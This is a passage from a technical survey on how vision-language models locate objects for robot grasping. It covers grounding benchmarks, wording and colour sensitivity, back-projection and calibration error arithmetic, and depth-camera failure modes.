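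Models rarely make such mistakes on older tests. Recent models score above 90% on RefCOCO, which uses short phrases and fairly simple scenes. Longer descriptions don't always make a test harder, because the model can match one distinctive word, such as the name of the only object of its kind, and ignore the rest. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this shortcut harder to use by leaving out any class with fewer than three objects in the picture, and a typical case has seven.

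The benchmark has 1,005 cases. In 204, the model must distinguish similar objects by their appearance, parts, written text or state. Another 300 depend on spatial relations or counting, and 300 involve objects that are tiny or partly hidden. In the remaining 201, the description matches nothing in the image. Half the targets cover less than 1% of the image. This is realistic for a robot, since the mug in the example covers about 0.8%.

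The best of 25 models, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, got 45.1% right, and most scored between 10% and 40%. Larger models did better, with Qwen3-VL's score rising from 21.1% at 2 billion parameters to 39.5% at 32 billion. These results are for models from 2025 with reasoning switched off. Letting a model reason first generally helped, and using a second model to choose the best of several attempts raised scores by up to 4.5 points.

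The low scores don't show which feature makes such scenes hard, because GroundingME has larger images, smaller targets, longer descriptions and more look-alikes than RefCOCO, all at once. Some of the failures may also be badly drawn boxes on the right object, since a box must reach an IoU of 0.5 to count as correct. To isolate the effect of look-alikes, an experimenter would have to keep the scene and the description the same and only add or remove a look-alike, such as a second mug.

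### Spatial relations

People often use position to say which of two mugs they mean, as in "the mug to the left of the bowl". To compare the positions of a mug and the bowl, a model has to find both objects. *Towards Grounded Visual Spatial Reasoning in Multi-Modal Vision Language Models* (2023) attributed earlier models' poor spatial answers partly to a failure to connect nouns with the right parts of the image.

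Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, tested whether a model needs to locate an object precisely to answer a spatial question about it. They used 614 photographs of two objects in simple arrangements. The model had to draw a box around each object in one task and choose the correct relation from four options in the other. They then replaced the image tokens covering one of the objects, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues had done. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, in percent.

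| Tokens replaced | Target box | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 96.1 |
| Those covering the target | 19.6 | 94.8 |
| Those covering the target, plus a margin of one token | 2.6 | 89.7 |
| The same number as in the row above, chosen at random | 83.3 | 94.5 |

Without the target's tokens, the model could rarely draw the box, but it still almost always got the relation right. Relation accuracy dropped by a similarly small amount in the LLaVA models, but that means much less because LLaVA-1.5 7B answered only 24.8% of the relation questions correctly even with those tokens, about what guessing would produce.

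Qwen2.5-VL may have kept answering correctly simply because the experiment replaced the tokens of only one object at a time. With only two objects in the picture, the position of one strongly hints at the position of the other. The image encoder also mixes information between neighbouring patches, so tokens next to the target may contain traces of it. The larger drop with the margin fits this explanation. When Liu, Li and colleagues stopped the language model from using the object tokens in any layer, relation accuracy fell towards chance. They conclude that the model needs some information tied to the objects, but not their exact boundaries, and leave open whether this also holds in crowded scenes.

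Spatial questions are therefore a poor test of pointing. A model may correctly answer that the mug is to the left of the bowl and still be unable to locate the mug's edges.

### Different words for the same request

A model's answer to a spatial question can also depend on how the question is worded. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) introduced TableTest, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects on a table. Its 4,032 pictures cover every ordered pair of 64 objects, with one object on the left and the other on the right. All three models tested could name at least 96% of the objects when they appeared alone.

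The team asked the models about left and right in eight ways. A person would find all of them easy, but the models' accuracy varied widely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight.

| Question | InstructBLIP | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true or false? | 50 | 86 | 95 |
| Is A to the left of or to the right of B? | 51 | 98 | 85 |
| Which of these four statements is false? | 38 | 44 | 43 |
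| "The [blank] is to the left of the [blank]" (or right) | 36 | 26 | 39 |

Two of the four statements in the third question were false, so guessing would have been right half the time. All three models did worse.

Khemlani and colleagues repeated the questions but replaced the picture with two sentences describing the scene. Llama 3.2 filled in both blanks correctly 96% of the time from the sentences, compared with 26% from the picture. It could do the task, but not reliably when it had to get the arrangement from an image.

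The order of the words also affected accuracy. When the question offered "left" and "right" as alternatives, the three models together answered correctly 88 to 89% of the time if the correct alternative came first and 66 to 70% if it came second. The cause is still unknown. To test whether the models tend to repeat the first option, Khemlani and colleagues added an irrelevant option, "inside of", to the question. Such a tendency should have made the models less accurate when "inside of" came first, but they were slightly more accurate.

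InstructBLIP's mistakes show that a model can answer correctly while barely using the picture. When asked to write the missing word, it was right 92% of the time if the answer was "left" and 12% if the answer was "right", so it must have written "left" in most cases. When asked to choose from four complete statements, it picked one containing "left" only 7% of the time.

All three models are old, and they answered in words rather than points. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), a study of models that generate robot actions, more recently tested a language component with the same weights as Qwen3-VL-8B. The first test asked whether an image matched an instruction, and was inconclusive because the model nearly always answered no. A follow-up asked it to name the object to move, the reference object and the final relation. Without an image, adding a description of the camera to the instruction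 changed none of its answers. With images, accuracy was 3.1 points lower when the description was added, but the uncertainty interval ran from a loss of 8.0 points to a gain of 1.7. Newer models may well be less sensitive to wording than those in TableTest, but this experiment, with ten text answers for each form of instruction, is too small to settle it.

Some rewordings should change the answer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests whether paraphrases affect models that score recordings of robots, rejects "amber block" as a substitute for "orange block" because it could refer to a different object. A robot facing both an orange block and a yellowish one would be right to treat the two instructions differently. TableTest largely avoids this problem, because "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" describe the same arrangement.

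### Objects that are not there

In TableTest's true-or-false questions, the models were right about 88% of the true statements but only 66% of the false ones. A request to point at something poses a similar but harder problem, because it doesn't ask whether the object exists. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) explains that the model has to recognise for itself that the premise is false. The hardest images are those from which someone has erased an object that fits the scene, because the surroundings still make it plausible. For example, a desk with a keyboard and a monitor suggests a mouse.

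Both studies that replaced image tokens had to guard against models reporting objects that were not in the image. The researchers erased each object from its photograph, filled the gap with background, and kept only cases where the model found the object in the original but not in the altered version. Schaumlöffel and colleagues started with 6,403 objects, and 2,248 passed this check for all three of their models. The rest failed because at least one model either missed the object in the original or still reported it after it was erased, so the count does not measure how often models reported erased objects.

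The false descriptions in *GroundingME* are more subtle. The picture may contain a suitable object, but the description gets a detail wrong, such as the text on the object. Most of the 25 models returned a box every time and so scored 0% on these cases, and larger models did no better.

Li, Li and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too few training descriptions that matched nothing in the image. To test this, they trained Qwen3-VL-8B further on a standard dataset with false descriptions mixed in. Its score on these cases rose from 0% to 27.9%. The training data is therefore at least part of the cause, though the retrained model still failed to reject nearly three quarters of the false descriptions. Some models also rejected a few false descriptions when they reasoned before answering.

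The answer format may also affect pointing errors. MolmoPoint's "no more points" option lets the model stop when nothing matches, and removing it led to more extra points in videos. But Clark and colleagues introduced the option to prevent overly long lists of points, and their ablation did not measure how often the model points when the requested object is absent.

### Colour and camera angle

*RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied how an object's colour and the camera's position affect simulated grasping. Its 2,127 test instances combine 141 colours, 21 camera positions, 9 camera angles and 9 distances with different shapes, starting positions and instructions. The researchers varied one visual factor at a time and kept the others at their defaults. GPT-4o and human reviewers checked that the scenes were clear, and the researchers adjusted the scenes until more than 95%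 passed.

One of the systems, MOKA, is a modular pipeline. Its VLM breaks the instruction into steps, GroundingDINO finds the objects, and a segmentation model outlines them so that the VLM can choose points for the robot. The table shows MOKA's success rate, in percent, with each of two VLMs.

| What varied | With Qwen-VL-Max | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 22.9 | 23.9 |
| Camera position | 38.1 | 68.2 |
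| Small changes in camera angle | 56.2 | 71.7 |
| Camera distance | 68.9 | 70.5 |

MOKA did far worse when the object's colour varied than when the colour stayed at its default and the camera moved slightly around the object. All the systems tended to do best with strong colours such as red and worst with greys, whites and other muted colours. Changing a simulated object's colour does not change its shape or the movement needed to pick it up, so the problem almost certainly lies in how the software interprets the image.

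The camera results are harder to interpret because moving the camera also changes which side of the object is visible, which can affect the choice of grasp as well as localisation. Every system tested, including the VLA, failed completely from some camera positions and did better from some others than from the original position.

In its abstract, *RoboView-Bias* names camera viewpoint as the most critical factor, but that ranking depends on the system and the test. The paper measures bias as the standard deviation of the success rate divided by its mean. For MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max, this was 139% for colour and 92% for camera position. In a separate experiment that varied both in a single fixed scene, camera position had the higher figure, at 139% against 100% for colour. Dividing by the mean also makes systems that often fail look more biased. For example, a standard deviation of 20 points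 gives 80% when the mean success rate is 25%, but 29% when it is 70%.

Liu, Liang and colleagues traced much of MOKA's colour problem to the words its VLM passes to GroundingDINO. The VLM described the same block as a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block" at different times. The two models also differed in how they named colours. In 17.8% of cases, replacing the VLM's colour word with the word for a similar colour noticeably raised GroundingDINO's confidence.

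The team then added a step that rewrites the instruction to include details visible in the image, so "stack the cube" becomes "put the small red cube on the larger cube". This cut MOKA's colour and instruction bias by 54.5%, which is good evidence that vague or inconsistent descriptions caused much of it. The other systems improved less. TiPToP avoids this weakness because its VLM draws the boxes itself instead of describing the object to a separate detector.

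### Deliberately altered images

The changes in *RoboView-Bias* are ones a robot could meet by chance, but an attacker can look for the change that does the most damage. An adversarial patch is a pattern designed to make a model give a wrong answer. It can be printed and placed in the scene or inserted into the image file, and to a person it may look like a sticker or a piece of coloured paper. Average success across ordinary colours and camera positions is weak evidence of how well a system would handle such a patch.

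The token-copying experiment by Schaumlöffel and colleagues gives some idea of why a patch might affect localisation. They enlarged the predicted box by adding features of the object to the area around it, without changing the object. But they edited the tokens inside the model, which is much easier than producing the same features with a pattern on a table. A printed patch would have to work through the camera and image encoder, under changing light and from different angles. In a modular pipeline, the resulting point or box would also have to lead to a wrong grasp after segmentation and planning. A test that checks only the model's answer can't show whether that happens, so a fair test would compare both points and grasps with and without the patch.

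### Tested causes and open explanations

Controlled experiments support several causes, at least for the models tested. How a model writes coordinates affects its accuracy, and the box it predicts depends on the image tokens that cover the object. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change a model's spatial answer. In MOKA, inconsistent descriptions account for much of the effect of colour. Models fail to reject false descriptions partly because their training lacked such examples.

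The reasons behind these effects are less certain. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that models handle "left" and "right" badly because internet captions seldom describe spatial relations, but they did not test this by training a model on better captions. Liu, Liang and colleagues think the preference for strong colours comes from the vision models that robot systems are built on, but this is also untested. The connector may discard details that a model needs for pointing, but the evidence is a correlation on other tasks, and that correlation disappears in Qwen2.5-VL.

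Most of the experiments on tokens and attention heads used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. These experiments require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't repeat them on Gemini Robotics-ER or GPT-6 Astra. They can still vary the wording, the object's colour, the image resolution and the number of similar objects, and measure how far the returned point moves. A developer can run the same tests with the robot's own camera and the objects the robot must pick up.

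## How does a point in an image become a position in space, and what error does that add?

A point in an image gives a direction from the camera but no distance, so a small mug nearby and a larger one farther away can cover the same pixels. Turning that direction into a position in the robot's coordinates requires a depth reading and a calibration. The geometry is simple enough that a developer can calculate the effect of most errors before running the robot.

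### From pixel to position

Back-projection treats the camera as a pinhole, with every ray of light passing in a straight line through one point. Let u be the pixel's column and v its row. The camera's axis meets the image at column cx and row cy, usually close to the middle, and the focal lengths in pixels are fx and fy. Inside the camera, the pixel lies u − cx to the side of the axis at a distance of fx. Outside, the object lies X to the side of the axis at depth Z. The two triangles have the same shape, so X/Z = (u − cx)/fx. Solving for X, and doing the same for the rows, gives

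X = (u − cx) Z / fx

Y = (v − cy) Z / fy

In the mug example, the model's point is 64 columns to the right of the axis and on the same row, so Y is zero and X is 64 × 800 / 600, or about 85 mm, as stated earlier.

Z is the distance measured along the camera's axis, which is shorter than the straight line from the lens to the object. Some depth maps store the straight-line distance instead. *AirAnchor* (2026), a navigation system for drones, uses straight-line distances, so it has to scale each ray to a length of one before multiplying by the depth. A developer who treated straight-line distance as Z would place the mug only 4.5 mm too deep, because it is near the centre of the image, but the error would be about 160 mm in the corner.

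The next step is a change of coordinates:

p_base = R p_camera + t

Here p_camera is the point (X, Y, Z), R is the rotation that lines up the camera's axes with the robot's, and t is the camera's position relative to the robot's base. Suppose the camera is 500 mm in front of the base and 900 mm above it, and the right side of the image is on the robot's right. The mug's rim is then 500 mm in front of the base, 85 mm to its right and 100 mm above it. With a wrist camera, R and t change whenever the arm moves.

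### How small errors carry through

If the errors in column and depth are small and independent, a first-order approximation gives the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the sideways position:

var(X) ≈ (Z/fx)² var(u) + ((u − cx)/fx)² var(Z)

For the mug, Z/fx is 1.33 mm per pixel, so a 10-pixel error in the model's point moves the target 13.3 mm. The multiplier on depth error is 64/600, or about 0.11, so a depth reading that is 10 mm off moves the target about 1 mm sideways and the full 10 mm up or down. At the left or right edge of the image, the multiplier is 0.53, and the same depth error moves the target about 5 mm sideways.

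An error of ten pixels is realistic for a VLM. In *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure*, Saccon, Faraci and colleagues (2026) photographed 151 tabletop scenes and asked several models for a box around each object. They compared the centre of each box with the position of a printed marker that appeared only in a second photograph of the same scene. In images 1920 pixels wide, the median error was 29.3 pixels for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 16.8 for GPT 5.4, equivalent to about 10 and 6 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide with the same field of view. Some of this error may come from markers that were not at the centre of their objects.

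Rounding the coordinates matters much less. On Google's scale from 0 to 1000, it moves the target by at most 0.4 mm at the mug. A higher-resolution image of the same scene wouldn't change this, because each step on the scale would cover more pixels but the same distance on the table.

Calibration errors can be as large as pointing errors. Angers, Darvish and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCulture*, derived an upper limit on the position error they cause:

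position error ≤ ‖Rε − I‖ · ‖p_camera‖ + ‖pε‖

Rε is the rotation error, I is the identity matrix (no rotation), and pε is the error in the camera's position. For small angles, the first factor is close to the angle in radians, which is 0.0175 for 1°. The effect of a rotation error therefore grows in proportion to the distance from the camera to the object, while an error in the camera's position adds a fixed amount. If the camera over the mug is tilted 1° from its calibration, the target moves 14.0 mm.

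If the 13.3 mm from pointing and the 14.0 mm from calibration are standard deviations of independent errors in the same direction, they combine to √(13.3² + 14.0²), or about 19 mm. Although both errors would look small on a screen, their combination is nearly twice the gripper's 10 mm clearance on each side.

This sum describes many robots, each with its own calibration error. On any one robot with a fixed camera, the calibration error is the same on every attempt. The pointing error will nearly cancel it on some attempts, and on others the two will add up to 27 mm. Averaging several answers from the model, as Google recommends, reduces only the scatter in pointing.

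A constant error is easier to correct once someone has measured it, but the correction depends on the type of error. A 1° tilt shifts every point at the mug's depth by roughly the same 14 mm, so subtracting one offset removes most of it. A 1° rotation about the camera's optical axis causes no shift directly under the lens, 1.5 mm at the mug and 7 mm at the left or right edge of the image, so no single offset can correct it.

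### How accurate are real calibrations?

Researchers can rarely check a calibration against a true value, because the exact position and angle of a camera's optics are hard to measure directly. *PlaneHEC* (2025) notes that they therefore usually judge accuracy by how well the robot reconstructs a scene or performs a task. Published figures come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

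The standard calibration method photographs a printed board with a known pattern from many arm positions. *AnchorHEC* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinary pictures of the surroundings, and calibrated a wrist camera and a fixed camera together on a real xArm6 robot. Mean errors were 12 to 19 mm and 1.0° to 1.5° with 15 or 25 arm positions, but rose to 35 to 80 mm and 1.6° to 4.5° with only five.

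Hwang and colleagues measured these errors against separate calibrations with a board, in which the board's estimated position scattered by 2.8 to 3.8 mm and its angle by 0.56° to 1.56°. The scatter in angle is about as large as the rotation error they reported, so the true rotation error could be noticeably smaller or larger. This scatter also suggests that the 1° in the mug example is not pessimistic, even for a robot calibrated with a board.

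The method was much more accurate in simulation. For a wrist camera looking at a tabletop, the mean error with 15 positions was 1.9 mm and 0.10°. Unlike real hardware, the simulated lens had no distortion and the simulated arm reported its position exactly. In one of the two real tests, the wrist camera's error was 65 mm when the software treated the arm's reported positions as exact, and 11 mm when it could make small corrections to them. In the other test, allowing these corrections raised the error from 9.7 to 13.1 mm.

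Other projects report errors from about a millimetre to more than two centimetres. *3D Hand-Eye Calibration for Collaborative Robot Arm* (2025) calibrates a camera by scanning the robot's base, and notes that imperfect cameras, noisy scans and differences between the real base and its computer model can add to its errors in practice. *Setup-Invariant Augmented Reality for Teaching by Demonstration with Surgical Robots* (2025) tested its calibration on 10 camera movements not used to compute it. The table's last column gives the sideways shift each rotation error would cause at the mug's distance of 0.8 m.

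| | Position error | Rotation error | Shift at 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3D Hand-Eye Calibration for Collaborative Robot Arm* | 1.3 mm | 0.39° | 5 mm |
| Hwang and colleagues, wrist camera, tabletop, 15 positions | 12.2 mm | 1.11° | 16 mm |
| Hwang and colleagues, fixed camera, tabletop, 15 positions | 17.5 mm | 1.46° | 20 mm |
| *Setup-Invariant Augmented Reality* | 9.3 mm | 2.29° | 32 mm |

In most rows, the rotation error would shift the point more than the position error would, although papers often put the position error first. The surgical camera works much closer to its target than 0.8 m, so its actual shift would be smaller.

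Calibration software commonly displays the reprojection error, which is the distance in pixels between where the calibrated model predicts the board's corners and where they appear in the image. A low reprojection error doesn't guarantee an accurate calibration between camera and arm. The surgical robot's was only about 0.03 pixels, so the lens model fitted very well, but the calibration between camera and arm was still off by 9 mm, partly because the arm reported its own position inaccurately.

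*PlaneHEC* reports a calibration error of 3.35 mm, compared with about 10 mm for the camera's own depth readings. Most of the error was along one axis, so the paper suggests correcting that axis by hand. *Robotic Arm-Based Spectral Sensing for Strawberry Positioning and Non-Destructive Sweetness Measurement* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 23.5 mm in the calibrated position. The strawberry system's developers chose the calibration method with the most repeatable results over the one with the smallest reported translation error, because an unstable calibration directly adds error to the target position.

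Calibrations also go out of date. Hwang and colleagues list remounting a camera, moving a fixed camera and gradual drift from vibration as reasons to recalibrate. *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* tested the effect of an outdated calibration in simulation, with 20 attempts in each of three altered set-ups. The robot succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts after calibrating itself, but in only 22 of 60 with the calibration from the original set-up. With the old calibration, it failed every time in the set-up where its coordinate frame had rotated by 90°, but did no worse where only the gripper had changed. That calibration included how commands move the robot's hand as well as the camera's position, so the camera accounts for only part of the drop in success.

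In the same experiment, the robot succeeded 44 times when given the simulator's exact camera position and coordinate frame, no better than the 50 times it succeeded with its own estimates. Once those estimates are accurate enough, other problems limit the success rate.

How much calibration error a robot can tolerate depends on the task. *Eye-in-Finger* (2025) deliberately added calibration errors to a robot that handles LEGO bricks. Working open-loop, the robot coped with small errors, but its success rate dropped sharply once they exceeded 0.8 mm. Angers and colleagues, who needed to insert a pipette into wells 9 mm across, named camera-to-robot calibration as one of their most significant sources of error. They had the robot correct its aim from new images as it moved, instead of relying on a single calculated position.

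### When the point crosses an edge

The variance formula works only if depth changes smoothly as the point moves. At the edge of an object, moving the point by one pixel can change the reading from the object's depth to the depth of whatever is behind it.

If the camera looks across the table instead of down at it, a point that falls just past an object's edge can take its depth from the wall behind. For an object 150 pixels to the right of the image centre and 0.5 m in front of the wall, this moves the target 500 mm deeper. It also moves the target 125 mm sideways, because back-projection multiplies the depth by 150/600. A slightly different point, still on the object, would have caused an error of a few millimetres. In the overhead view of the mug, the depth error is smaller because the table is only 100 mm below the rim, but it could still send the gripper into the table.

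Readings at an edge can also fall between the two surfaces. *Modeling Depth Ambiguity* (2026) found that several networks that estimate depth from ordinary images leave "flying points", which lie on no real surface, wherever depths differ sharply. If an edge pixel gave a depth halfway between the object and the wall, the target would be 250 mm too deep and 62 mm too far to the side. The paper's own network predicts several weighted depths for each pixel. This removes most of the flying points, but the network still distorts small, thin structures.

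A simple precaution is to read the depth at several pixels and take the median. *AirAnchor* uses a square of 5 by 5 pixels around the point and discards the point if none of them has a valid reading. This guards against missing or faulty pixels, but it doesn't help if the point is several pixels past the object's edge, because all 25 readings then come from the background.

A mask provides many more depth readings, and they cover the object itself. Saccon and colleagues used a depth camera and four segmentation models to compare the median depth over the whole mask with the depth of a single pixel at the centre of the mask's bounding box. GPT 5.4 labelled the objects in every case. The table gives the median error and the root mean squared error (RMSE) in millimetres. RMSE gives extra weight to large errors.

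| Segmentation model | Mask, median | Mask, RMSE | One pixel, median | One pixel, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 11.6 | 84.3 | 14.4 | 209.2 |
| SAM 2 | 17.5 | 89.0 | 15.5 | 163.4 |
| SAM 1 | 13.2 | 108.7 | 14.9 | 217.0 |
| FastSAM | 15.4 | 175.8 | 18.3 | 237.3 |

The median errors differ by only 2 or 3 mm, and with SAM 2 the single pixel was slightly better. The mask's main advantage is a lower RMSE, which with SAM 3 is less than half the single pixel's. A method with a median error of 14 mm can have an RMSE of 209 mm only if a few of its readings are very far off. For example, if one reading in 25 were off by a metre and the rest were perfect, the RMSE would be 200 mm. A robot that reads one pixel will therefore seem to work in most tests but occasionally reach far past its target.

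Even with the mask, the RMSE was 84 mm, so some errors were still large, perhaps because masks covered the wrong region or labels were attached to the wrong object. Masks also didn't consistently improve the position within the image. With SAM 3, GPT 5.4's median position error fell from 16.8 to 15.2 pixels, but its RMSE rose from 48.6 to 77.9 pixels.

### Why the surface is not the object

A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest surface, so a back-projected point lies on the outside of the object. If the 65 mm mug is viewed from the side, the point at the middle of the mug in the image is about 32 mm in front of the mug's central axis. A gripper sent to this point as if it were the centre will stop short, and its fingertips will close on the front of the mug or slip off it.

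Taking the median depth over a mask doesn't solve this problem, because it gives the typical depth of the visible surface. When the camera looks down from above, this can even be the wrong surface. If the mug's wall is 4 mm thick, the opening makes up about three quarters of the mug's area in the image, so the median depth is inside the mug, well below the rim the camera was supposed to measure. With a roll of tape, the centre of the mask lies in the hole, so combining that pixel with the median depth gives a point in empty space.

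To get around this, developers can estimate the hidden surface, as in Kashyap's work on single-view shape completion, or pass the whole point cloud to a grasp-planning network. *VLBiMan* (Zhou and Jia, 2025) instead uses a single human demonstration for a robot with two arms. For each object, the system chooses a reference point, such as the centre of the mask for a pen or the place where a standing cup meets the table. In a new scene, it calculates how far the reference point has moved since the demonstration and moves the demonstrated grasp by the same amount. The gap between the reference point and the object's centre cancels out if the object has the same shape and the camera's view of it is similar.

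In real trials of six tasks, this system succeeded 85.3% of the time with the demonstrated objects in new places and 78.0% with different objects of the same kind. Differences in shape could explain some of the drop, but the trials do not separate their effect from that of other difficulties with new objects.

Cropping the point cloud exactly to the mask can also cause grasps to fail. In *LangGrasp*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a screwdriver handle, a knife handle, a basket handle and an apple, with ten attempts each. The robot succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts when the grasp-planning network received only the points inside the mask, and in 29 of 40 when they widened the mask to include the edges and a little background. They counted only attempts with a valid mask, so poor segmentation can't explain the difference. They attribute it to the tight crop removing nearby surfaces,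 which the network's proposed grasps then hit.

Grasp planning and depth reading therefore work best with different masks. Extra background in the mask helps the planner avoid collisions but adds wrong values to the depth reading. A careful developer would widen the mask for planning and use the original, or a slightly smaller one, for depth.

### Mistakes in the software

Some of the largest errors come from code that misinterprets correct numbers from the model and sensors. Many of these errors vanish at the centre of the image, where a developer is likely to put the first test object. Objects placed near the corners are much more likely to expose them.

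Google's models put the vertical coordinate before the horizontal one, while most graphics software does the opposite. If code swaps the two coordinates in the answer for the mug, [500, 600], it gets column 320, row 288, and sends the gripper 107 mm from the correct position. The mistake would have no effect at [500, 500] because the two coordinates are equal.

**Resized or padded images.** Developers often add blank strips to make an image square before sending it to a model. Suppose the software adds 80 rows above and 80 below a 480-row image, then converts the model's answer as if the image still had 480 rows. Every point moves a quarter of the way towards the middle row. The mug is on that row, so nothing looks wrong, but the point for an object 120 rows higher is off by 30 pixels, or 40 mm. If all the padding is at the bottom, the mug's point is off by 60 pixels, or 80 mm.

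Resizing the image causes a similar problem if the developer forgets to scale cx, cy, fx and fy to match. Suppose the camera's factory values are for an image 1280 pixels wide, with the centre at column 640 and a focal length of 1200 pixels. Using those values with a half-size image would place a mug at column 384 171 mm to the left of the axis, when it is actually 85 mm to the right.

Mistakes in scale may also distort published comparisons of models. In tests by Saccon and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 named 92.4% of objects correctly, but its boxes had a median position error of 240.5 pixels and an RMSE of 252.4. GPT 5.4's RMSE was almost three times its median, as one would expect if most answers were good and a few were bad. Qwen's median and RMSE are close, which suggests that its errors were nearly all the same size. This looks more like a consistent mistake in scale or format than an inability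 to locate objects. That is only a guess, since the paper does not test it, but a developer who sees this pattern should check the coordinate format before rejecting the model.

Real lenses bend straight lines, especially near the edges of the image, and the back-projection formulas don't account for this distortion. The common correction moves each point towards or away from the image centre by an amount that depends on a coefficient, k1, and grows with the cube of the point's distance from the centre. With k1 at 0.25, ignoring distortion would shift the mug's estimated position by about 0.2 mm, and that of an object at the right edge of the image by about 30 mm.

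*Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* tested the effect on grasping in simulation. One set-up had a lens with this amount of distortion, as well as a new gripper, camera position and lighting. In that set-up, the robot succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts when it estimated the distortion and in 1 of 20 when it assumed a perfect lens. Assuming a perfect lens probably did more than misplace individual points, because the robot also used that assumption to work out where its camera was.

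**Misaligned colour and depth.** The VLM finds a pixel in the colour image, but the distance comes from a depth image, usually from a different sensor. The camera used by Saccon and colleagues produces colour images of 1920 by 1080 pixels and depth images of 640 by 576, so the same pixel coordinates refer to different places in each. The software has to register the images by matching each colour pixel to its depth reading. Resizing them to match isn't enough, because the lenses are side by side and have slightly different views. If the lenses were 30 mm apart and both images had a focal length of 600 pixels, a mug 0.8 m away would shift by about 22 pixels between them. The mug's centre would be only about 24 pixels from its edge, so software that only resized the images would take the centre's depth from a point near the edge.

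When the camera is mounted on the robot's wrist, the software needs the arm's position at the moment of the picture to calculate where the object is. If the arm is moving at 250 mm per second and its position is recorded 50 milliseconds before or after the picture, the calculated location is off by 12.5 mm. Stopping the arm before taking the picture avoids this error.

The object can also move while the model is running or the arm is moving. An open-loop robot then misses by the distance the object moved. Zhou and Jia tested a system that keeps tracking the object and starts a grasp only after the object has settled. When they moved each object by hand once before the grasp, the success rate on the six tasks fell from 85.0% to 70.0%. With five moves, it fell to 50.8%.

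## When is the depth reading itself wrong?

The calculations so far assumed a small error in the depth reading and traced its effect on the gripper. Some readings are off by far more, and others are missing altogether. In *HUGS*, a study of grasping with multi-fingered hands, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) name calibration and depth reconstruction as important remaining bottlenecks in their tests on real robots. The quality of a reading depends mainly on the type of camera, the distance and the object's material.

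### Three ways to measure distance

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. A near object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, and software computes the depth from this shift, called the disparity. If the disparity is d pixels, the focal length is f pixels and the lenses are a distance b apart (the baseline), the depth is

Z = f b / d

Suppose the camera over the mug has two lenses 50 mm apart, roughly the baseline of Intel's RealSense D435, a common robot camera. The disparity is then 37.5 pixels for the mug's rim, 0.8 m away, and 33.3 pixels for the table, 0.9 m away, a difference of only about four pixels.

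To measure the disparity, the software has to find the same spot in both pictures, usually by comparing small patches. This works badly on a plain white surface, where every patch looks alike. Many cameras, including the D435, therefore project infrared dots onto the scene to give the software something to match, a method called active stereo.

A structured-light camera replaces one of the two lenses with a projector. The software has a stored copy of the projected pattern and measures how far the pattern has shifted in the picture. The same formula applies, with b as the distance between projector and lens.

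Time-of-flight cameras measure how long light takes to travel to a surface and back, so they don't need the surface to have texture. A 1 mm change in depth alters the round trip by less than 7 trillionths of a second, so most vary the brightness of the light in a regular rhythm and measure how far the returning rhythm lags behind.

### How stereo error grows with distance

Differentiating the stereo formula shows how a small matching error affects depth. The derivative of Z with respect to d is −f b / d², and substituting d = f b / Z turns this into −Z² / (f b). If σd is the standard deviation of the disparity, the standard deviation of the depth is

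σZ = Z² σd / (f b)

*Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) derives the same relationship and gives a matching error of about 0.1 pixels for a camera without a projector. For the mug's rim, the depth error is then 800² × 0.1 / (600 × 50), or about 2 mm. The table shows the depth error at other distances for the same matching error.

| Distance | Disparity (pixels) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
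| 0.4 m | 75 | 0.5 mm |
| 0.8 m | 37.5 | 2.1 mm |
| 1.6 m | 18.8 | 8.5 mm |
| 3.0 m | 10 | 30 mm |

Doubling the distance makes the depth error four times as large. The same is true of structured-light cameras. In *Noise in Structured-Light Stereo Depth Cameras* (2015), a disparity error of one pixel corresponds to a depth error of 8.2 mm at 2 feet and 51.1 mm at 5 feet.

A developer can reduce the error by moving the camera closer, choosing a longer baseline or using more pixels. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) found that four times as many pixels halved the depth error. This matches the formula, because f doubles when the same view spans twice as many pixels in each direction. The drawback of a longer baseline is that the two pictures differ more and each lens misses a different part of the object.

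The formula describes random error, which averaging can reduce. An error in a stereo camera's own calibration, between its two lenses, shifts every reading in the same direction. *Why Having 10,000 Parameters in Your Camera Model is Better Than Twelve* (2019) calculates that a constant disparity error of 0.05 pixels shifts the measured depth of a surface 2 m away by about 6 mm. Tests on the D435 and a similar camera found errors consistent with this, often about half a centimetre and more than 1 cm in parts of the image.

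### What makes a reading fail

Glass lets most light through and bends it. The camera may then measure the table behind a tumbler, or receive too little light to measure anything. Polished metal reflects light in one direction, usually away from the sensor. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *HDCNet* that structured-light and time-of-flight cameras assume a surface scatters light back towards them, so both materials can produce a hole in the depth map or a false value. If the mug in the example were clear glass, the camera could measure the table instead of the rim, giving a depth 100 mm too large.

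Thin parts are difficult for stereo cameras because stereo works by matching image patches, and a patch wider than the part also contains background. Rustler, Volprecht and Hoffmann (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications*, photographed a pitcher with four cameras. The ZED 2 missed half of the handle, and the RealSense D455 filled in the gap between the handle and the body. A robot using the D455's reading would find no room for a finger behind the handle.

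Holes can also form next to the edge of a near object, whatever its material. A strip of background there is visible to only one of the two lenses, so the software can't match it. The strip's width in pixels equals the difference between the object's disparity and the background's. It would be about 4 pixels for the mug's rim against the table, and 14 pixels if the background were a wall half a metre behind the rim.

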